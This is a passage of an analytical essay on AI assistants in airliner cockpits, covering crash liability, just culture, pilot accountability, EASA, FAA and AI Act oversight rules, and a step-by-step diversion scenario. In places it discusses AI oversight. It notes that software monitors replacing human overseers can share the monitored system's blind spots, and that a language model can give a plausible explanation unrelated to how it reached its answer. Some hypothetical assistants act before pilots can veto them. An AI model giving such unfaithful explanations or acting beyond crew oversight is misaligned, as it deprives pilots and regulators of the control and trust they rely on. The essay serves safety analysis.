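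Airways Magazine's *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the appeals court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" because the companies could have acted sooner on probe icing and inadequate training. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum, which Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) equates to a few minutes of either company's revenue. Both said they would appeal to France's highest court. The president of the victims' association, who lost her son, said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots.

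The verdict is good evidence that blame can shift from the crew to the makers, though it took 17 years. The word "solely" is hard to accept because other crews had coped with the same failure. What this crew did therefore made a difference, even if better training might have changed it. The courts also had a different task from the investigators, who try to explain an accident so that it doesn't happen again. A criminal court has to decide whether a defendant was negligent and whether that negligence caused the deaths.

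After an accident, the worker most directly involved has sometimes suffered far more than the company involved. On the night of the Überlingen collision, the Swiss controller was working alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the controller's employer, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

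Prosecutors in Japan charged a captain after his MD-11 pitched violently on its way to Nagoya in 1997 and a flight attendant later died. Much of the case was about what he had done to the controls while the autopilot was flying, and the prosecutors used the accident report as evidence. A court acquitted him in 2004, but the trial still gave pilots who followed it a reason to be careful about what they tell investigators.

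Pilots rarely pay compensation themselves. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, the airline owes compensation for a passenger's death up to a fixed amount whether or not anyone was at fault, and more unless it can show that it wasn't negligent. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product, so victims can claim against the maker of a defective assistant without proving negligence. But pilots can lose their job, licence and reputation, and in some countries their freedom, and a manufacturer can't take on those losses by paying damages.

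### Just culture

Many aviation errors are known only because the people who made them reported them. EU Regulation 376/2014 protects these reports through a principle it calls "just culture". Organisations don't punish front-line staff for acts or decisions that fit their experience and training, but they don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

Under the regulation, an employer can't penalise staff because of information about them in their own report or a colleague's. National authorities must not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they learned of only through a report. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. The regulation also leaves national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor can still bring charges after a crash.

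An assistant that logs everything could bypass much of this protection, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a captain accepts a wrong altitude from the software, notices, and corrects it. If she reports the mistake, the regulation protects her. But if the assistant has already sent the event to her manager, it is less clear that the protection applies, because the airline learned of the mistake from the log. An airline could close this gap by treating the assistant's logs like confidential reports and routing them through the person who already handles flight data.

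The words "experience and training" will also matter more. An airline can't reasonably expect pilots to recognise a new assistant's rarer errors after an hour's briefing. A pilot who follows bad advice in the way the airline taught has a good defence under just culture, and the airline needs to explain its training.

### Can a pilot answer for what an assistant chose?

In one of Berlenga's scenarios, an AI controller's failure let two aircraft get too close, without further consequences. Asked who should be accountable, 39 per cent of respondents chose the organisation running the service, 27 per cent chose the authority that approved or oversaw it, and only 6 per cent chose the human controller working alongside the AI. But respondents were told that the AI caused the failure, which an investigation usually has to find out. They also had to pick one party, although several might share the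 blame.

EASA's position is that the user stays accountable up to Level 2. This is simple and keeps somebody on board responsible, but it treats very different cases alike. Suppose an assistant recommends Lisbon, a notice of the airport's closure is on the screen, and the captain has ten minutes to decide. It is fair to hold her responsible for going there, because checking that an airport is open is ordinary work for a pilot, but that wouldn't clear the manufacturer of an assistant that ignored the notice.

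Now suppose the notice reached only the assistant, which did not pass it on to the captain. She approved the diversion, and the log records that she pressed the button, but she could see nothing to indicate that the choice was wrong. Blaming her would be unfair even though she had full authority to refuse. Blaming her would be equally unfair if the assistant had acted before she had time to check or object.

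A pilot can fairly answer for an assistant's choice if the pilot had the information to judge it, enough time, a working way to refuse, and training that covered this kind of error. The approval itself doesn't prove that any of these conditions were met. ECA and IFALPA similarly say that people who remain accountable must keep a matching degree of control and understanding.

Hindsight could distort how people judge a pilot, whether the pilot followed the assistant's advice or rejected it. After a crash, people will ask why the pilot didn't check bad advice, or they will see from the log that the pilot rejected good advice. A cautious pilot may decide that agreeing with the assistant is easier to defend, whatever the other evidence suggests. The associations warn about this kind of behaviour, in which people try to shift liability at the expense of the best decision. A pilot who behaved this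 way would also no longer be a useful check on the assistant.

Airlines could reduce the pressure on pilots to accept an AI assistant's advice by reviewing a sample of accepted and rejected advice from flights that ended safely. If managers review rejections only after something has gone wrong, nearly every rejection they see will look like a mistake.

Judging these cases fairly requires a record. ECA and IFALPA want strict limits on data, but they also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what the system showed a pilot at any moment. The two demands are compatible if the record mostly covers the system. To find out whether a captain could have caught a bad diversion, investigators need the assistant's advice, the information behind it, the time it appeared and the buttons she pressed, but they will seldom need physiological data such as her pulse.

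## What regulators require of designers

An AI assistant built into an airliner has to meet certification rules written for ordinary cockpit equipment. Those rules don't mention AI, but they require predictable behaviour and a quick way to disconnect the autopilot. EASA's requirements specifically for AI were still drafts in September 2026, although it has already applied some of its AI guidance to individual projects.

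### Rules that already bind

Two rules for large aeroplanes matter most here, and they have the same numbers in Europe and the United States. The first, 25.1302, covers installed equipment that pilots use from their seats. The manufacturer has to show that trained pilots can safely do everything the equipment is meant for. In outline, the rule requires:

- the controls and information that each task needs
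- controls and displays that are clear, usable in the time available, and show the effects of what the crew does
- behaviour that is "predictable and unambiguous" and lets the crew intervene
- help, as far as practicable, in managing the errors that crews are likely to make

EASA considers existing rules of this kind sufficient for Level 1A, where software only helps pilots gather or analyse information. From Level 1B, where software helps pilots decide, EASA wants designers to do more, starting with providing explanations.

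The requirement that behaviour be "predictable" may be harder for language models to meet than anything in the new drafts. In AeroCopilotBench, models often left out a step that they had taken in another run of the same kind of emergency. A designer could fairly read the rule as covering only behaviour that matters to the flight, which would allow the wording of an answer to vary but not the omission of a step that puts out a fire.

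The second rule, 25.1329, covers autopilots and automatic throttles. Each pilot must have a disconnect button within reach while holding the controls, and there must be a distinct warning when the autopilot disconnects. The displays must show the active mode and any mode set to take over. The autopilot also must not create a hazard, as the one at Nagoya did in 1994, when a pilot pushes or pulls against it.

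An assistant that flies the aircraft through the autopilot would have these protections, but they cover only part of what it does. Disconnecting the autopilot doesn't remove a wrong route from the flight management computer or stop the assistant from talking to controllers.

An assistant on a portable tablet, like the one Stanford tested in a Learjet, comes under operating rules separate from those for installed equipment. In Europe, these rules generally limit such apps to functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Tablet assistants could therefore reach cockpits sooner and with less evidence, even though bad advice about a diversion is just as misleading on a tablet as on an installed system.

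### Where the European drafts stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the rules cover data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal in 2026 would connect this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. The comment period closed in March 2026. On 10 September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal.

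The second proposal will matter more to designers because it will determine where the general principles become duties. EASA intends to amend all related certification specifications, and its terms of reference also list the rules on aircrew licensing and medical fitness.

The first proposal sets two firm limits. EASA told Halldale that it would initially cap how critical an AI system's function could be, and that it would bar safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers would have to train a new version on the ground and put it through a controlled change process. Billings wanted much the same in 1991. The ban on in-service learning means pilots wouldn't have to deal with an assistant whose behaviour had changed since their training.

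EASA's concept papers set out what the agency expects to ask of applicants, but they aren't binding by themselves. Issue 2 dates from March 2024. EASA took comments on Proposed Issue 3 until 12 August 2026 and still called it "proposed" in a September conference paper.

A concept paper can become binding on one manufacturer before any general rule exists. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design with features that the existing rules don't cover. Special conditions let EASA deal with new technology quickly, but pilots and rival manufacturers have less chance to influence them than they do with general rules.

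### What EASA would ask for

In objective HF-04 of Issue 2, EASA asks designers for a system that can request a cross-check from the user when procedures require someone to validate its decision. At Level 2A, users should be able to "double check or veto any decision/action taken by the AI-based system." EASA wants this to allow "timely intervention" but doesn't give a minimum time, so the designer has to choose one and justify it.

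Under a related objective, HF-05, the system should be able to "process and act upon a proposal rejection from the end user." This would rule out an assistant that kept recommending Lisbon after the captain had rejected it.

Under objective EXP-12, an **explanation** should give the pilot enough information to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests including the goal, the circumstances the system considered, any trade-offs and the sources of its data. The explanation should come before an action that affects the flight. If an assistant could lower the landing gear, for example, the crew would need to know first, because lowering it changes how the aircraft performs. EASA accepts that an explanation may have to wait in an emergency.

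EASA's advice on how much detail to give is less convincing. It suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who don't may want more. Pilots who trust an assistant too much would then get the least information to help them catch its mistakes. The experimental assistant in *Adjust for Trust* instead challenges users who trust it a lot, which seems safer.

Objective HF-09 covers the **hand-over of tasks** and says it should be possible to change who does what during the flight. A pilot could tell the assistant to handle the radio until landing, or just to run one check. The system could also adjust the division of work, as long as both sides know about the change. That condition is hard to meet, and the captain of Lion Air 610 didn't meet it when he handed over to the first officer sitting next to him.

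For **speech**, objectives HF-10 to HF-15 ask a designer to build a system that:

- acknowledges what the pilot wants
- detects when the pilot may have misunderstood it, and sorts the problem out
- stays quiet while others are talking, unless it has something more urgent
- tells pilots what it can and can't do

EASA includes the last of these because people tend to expect too much of a machine that talks like a person.

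EASA asks designers to assess whether the system could erode its users' skills and to address that risk through training. Much of the remedy therefore depends on airlines, which will have to pay for the practice.

One objective could work against pilots. Under HF-07, the system should detect poor decisions by the user when time is short, then alert and assist the user. EASA suggests the software could detect stress in the pilot's voice, which comes close to the emotion recognition that EU law restricts at work. Comparing the chosen airport with the list of closed ones would detect some poor decisions without voice analysis.

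### What Proposed Issue 3 adds

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the 2026 draft's opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3 systems, which have full authority. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system sends an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" monitors the Level 3 system in place of a person.

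Oversight delegated to a second piece of software is hard to accept as human oversight. The second program might catch many of the first one's faults, and it won't get bored. But if both have the same gap in their data, neither will detect the resulting problem, and no person will be there to question their output.

The draft also proposes giving designers credit for a "net safety benefit." Aviation software gets an assurance level based on how much harm its failure could do, and a higher level requires more evidence. Under the proposal, a system that clearly makes flying safer overall could drop one level. According to the same blog post, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would have to approve it.

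The argument for this is good, because regulators certifying a system have traditionally counted the harm it might do and ignored the accidents it might prevent. But MCAS is a reason for caution, because a milder classification let Boeing skip analyses that could have exposed the flaw. Designers who claim a safety benefit should have to prove it with evidence that doesn't depend on the analysis they could skip at the lower level.

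### How the AI Act reaches a cockpit

The EU's AI Act has detailed requirements for high-risk AI, but they apply to airliners only indirectly. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in certain products, including some aviation products, from most of the Act. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety law to require that future aviation rules on AI safety components take the high-risk requirements "into account." NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to that instruction.

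One of those requirements, Article 14, covers human oversight. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state. A factory robot can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the designer of a cockpit assistant has to decide what the aircraft does when a pilot stops the assistant. Holding the current heading and altitude would often be sensible, but not if the aircraft is flying towards high ground.

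Article 14 refers to oversight by "natural persons," meaning human beings. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA designed delegated oversight to satisfy this article, which is hard to reconcile with the article's wording. EASA has some flexibility because aviation rules only have to take the article into account, but if software can count as the human overseer, the requirement loses most of its purpose.

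The EU has since delayed the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready and some countries hadn't appointed enforcement authorities. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The law moved the start dates from August 2026 to December 2027 and from August 2027 to August 2028.

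The delay has little direct effect on the design of cockpit assistants, because EASA's rules have their own timetable. It matters more for software that evaluates workers, which the Act treats as high-risk in every industry. An airline that used AI to score its pilots from cockpit data would have until December 2027 to comply.

### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan and creates no duties. It proposes to work within existing aviation rules, start with lower-risk uses and learn from experience. Like EASA, the FAA separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, and treats the second as a harder problem.

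The FAA also tells people to treat AI as a tool and avoid personifying it, so that responsibility stays with the humans who design and use it. EASA is less consistent. It avoids the term "situation awareness" for machines because the term sounds too human, but on an earlier page it predicts that AI systems "will soon become teammates." If the FAA sticks to its principle, a manufacturer will find it harder to argue in the United States that software has taken over a crew member's duties.

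The two regulators may also ask for different evidence. Warwick writes in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation* that Europe and the United States struggle to harmonise their aviation rules because their rulemaking processes differ so much. Airliners need approval in both markets, so manufacturers could have to test the same assistant twice. Pilots have one binding advantage in the US, where a 2020 law requires the FAA to validate assumptions about how crews will respond.

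### A diversion, step by step

Suppose an airliner is over the Atlantic with a sick passenger, and the captain says, "We'd better divert." An assistant picks up the word, proposes an airport, loads a route and flies it. If it only proposed the airport, it would be Level 1B. Because it can also load and fly the route on the pilot's instruction, it is at least 2A. Applying the existing rules and EASA's objectives to each step gives roughly this:

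| Step | Pilots must see | They can refuse | They can undo | Evidence a certifier would want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects "divert" | What request the assistant detected | The request, by pressing a button or ignoring it | Nothing has changed yet | Missed requests and false starts, in cockpit noise and with many accents |
| Proposes an airport | Alternatives, reasons, age of the data, anything unchecked | Every option, including in favour of an unlisted airport | A choice they have already made | Trials in which some of the proposals are wrong |
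| Loads the route | Old and new routes together, with altitudes and fuel on arrival | The draft, before it becomes active | The change, by restoring the old route | Trials with errors planted in the route |
| Flies the route | Active mode, next turn, controller's clearance | The first turn | The assistant's control, at once | Surprise failures with ordinary crews |

The first step carries some risk because pilots often talk about diverting without meaning to do it. If a crew mentioned it five times on a flight and the assistant mistook 2 per cent of those mentions for requests, it would start by mistake on about one flight in ten. Requiring a button press would prevent most of these false starts. The assistant would then be unable to help a crew that hadn't thought to ask, but a warning that an airport is closed doesn't need to depend on the crew saying "divert."

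When the assistant proposes an airport, the crew needs to know what the assistant hasn't checked. "Lisbon, 40 minutes, good hospital" sounds complete even if the assistant has no current notices about the runway. A certifier should want to see crews receive some bad proposals and reject them. If 29 crews in a row caught a bad proposal, the certifier could be 95 per cent confident that similar crews would catch at least 90 per cent of such proposals. This test is feasible, but each type of mistake would need a separate one.

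An error in loading a route has caused a disaster without any AI. In 1995 the crew of American Airlines Flight 965, approaching Cali in Colombia, wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo. They entered the letter R and accepted the first result, which was another beacon, near Bogotá. The autopilot turned the Boeing 757 towards it, and the aircraft hit a mountain while the crew were trying to get back on course. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

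The computer made a change that the pilots had entered and confirmed. Requiring a button press is therefore not enough. The assistant should draw the new route over the old one, so that a turn towards the wrong city would be obvious, and one pilot should check the new route before the other activates it.

Once the aircraft turns, "undo" gets less useful every minute. If the new airport is in the opposite direction from the old destination, each minute flown towards it uses a minute of fuel and adds about another minute to the journey back. A crew with 20 minutes of spare fuel would therefore have only about ten minutes to change its mind. The display should count down to that point, because after it the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot but may not have enough fuel to reach the old destination.

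The designer also has to decide whether the autopilot disconnect button stops the assistant too. It should, and the assistant should stay off at least until a pilot restarts it. Otherwise the assistant could re-engage the autopilot while the captain is trying to work out why the aircraft turned.

### Too slow or too permissive?

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that the aviation industry is considering whether compliance could slow development or affect competition, and that adapting may need significant investment. In 2024 EASA was aiming for Level 2 around 2035 and didn't expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. Companies such as Merlin want to move much faster.

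Delaying a good assistant could also lead to deaths in accidents it would have prevented. This is the industry's best argument, and it is strongest for simple functions such as warning that an airport has closed. A small company that sells such a warning shouldn't need the same evidence as one whose software flies the aircraft. EASA says it agrees, and would match the evidence it requires to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

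The argument is much weaker for software that controls the flight path. No company has yet shown that its assistant prevents more accidents than it causes, so nobody knows whether waiting leads to more deaths or fewer. Going ahead without evidence can also be expensive. By common estimates, the 737 MAX crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

Pilots' unions think the drafts allow AI too much authority. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that might seem to give AI even limited operational authority. EASA's Level 2 would give AI such authority, particularly at 2B, where the system makes some decisions itself.

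The association's position would be hard to apply literally. Airliners already have conventional software that limits what pilots can do, and it would be odd to ban a safer version because it used machine learning. But the association is right that the drafts give designers a lot of discretion. A "timely" chance to veto a turn could mean two seconds or thirty. The second proposal should require designers to measure how long ordinary crews take to notice and reject a bad action, including when they are busy, and to allow at least that long whenever the emergency permits.

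### Requirements that nobody can test yet

Engineers can test a disconnect button, the force needed to overpower an autopilot, and whether a rejected proposal stays rejected, but they don't yet have reliable tests for several of EASA's other objectives.

Under Objective EXP-17, designers should ensure that an explanation is valid, but Issue 2 doesn't include a method for demonstrating this. A language model can explain its answer with a sensible reason that had little to do with how it produced that answer. Engineers can check whether the facts in the reason are true, and they can change one of those facts to see whether the answer changes. Neither check proves that the explanation will be right in an emergency nobody has tested.

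The objective on misunderstandings has a similar problem. EASA suggests that the software check pilots' actions after it speaks for an inappropriate response. But a pilot who turns the other way may have misunderstood the software or may be avoiding a thunderstorm. Software that questioned every unexpected action would soon annoy pilots, and nobody has established how many false alarms they would tolerate before ignoring it.

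There is also no good measure of shared awareness between a pilot and a machine. Pilots' own ratings of it are unreliable, so researchers could pause a simulator, ask the pilot what the assistant will do next, and compare the answer with what the assistant actually does. This would test whether pilots can predict the machine, but it would leave out most of what EASA means by sharing a picture of the situation.

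EASA notes that its guidance on 25.1302, the existing rule on crew errors, treats the probability of such errors as impossible to predict. Designers can reduce errors and help pilots recover from them, but they can't reliably estimate how often a crew will accept a bad diversion when they do a safety analysis.

Loss of skill is the hardest to test before certification, because it may take years to appear. Proposed Issue 3 allows "shadow operations," in which a system runs to gather real-world data before anyone relies on it. Those flights could show how often its advice would have been wrong, but not how relying on it every day affects pilots. A regulator could instead approve an assistant on condition that airlines regularly test their pilots without it, and withdraw the approval if the results got worse.
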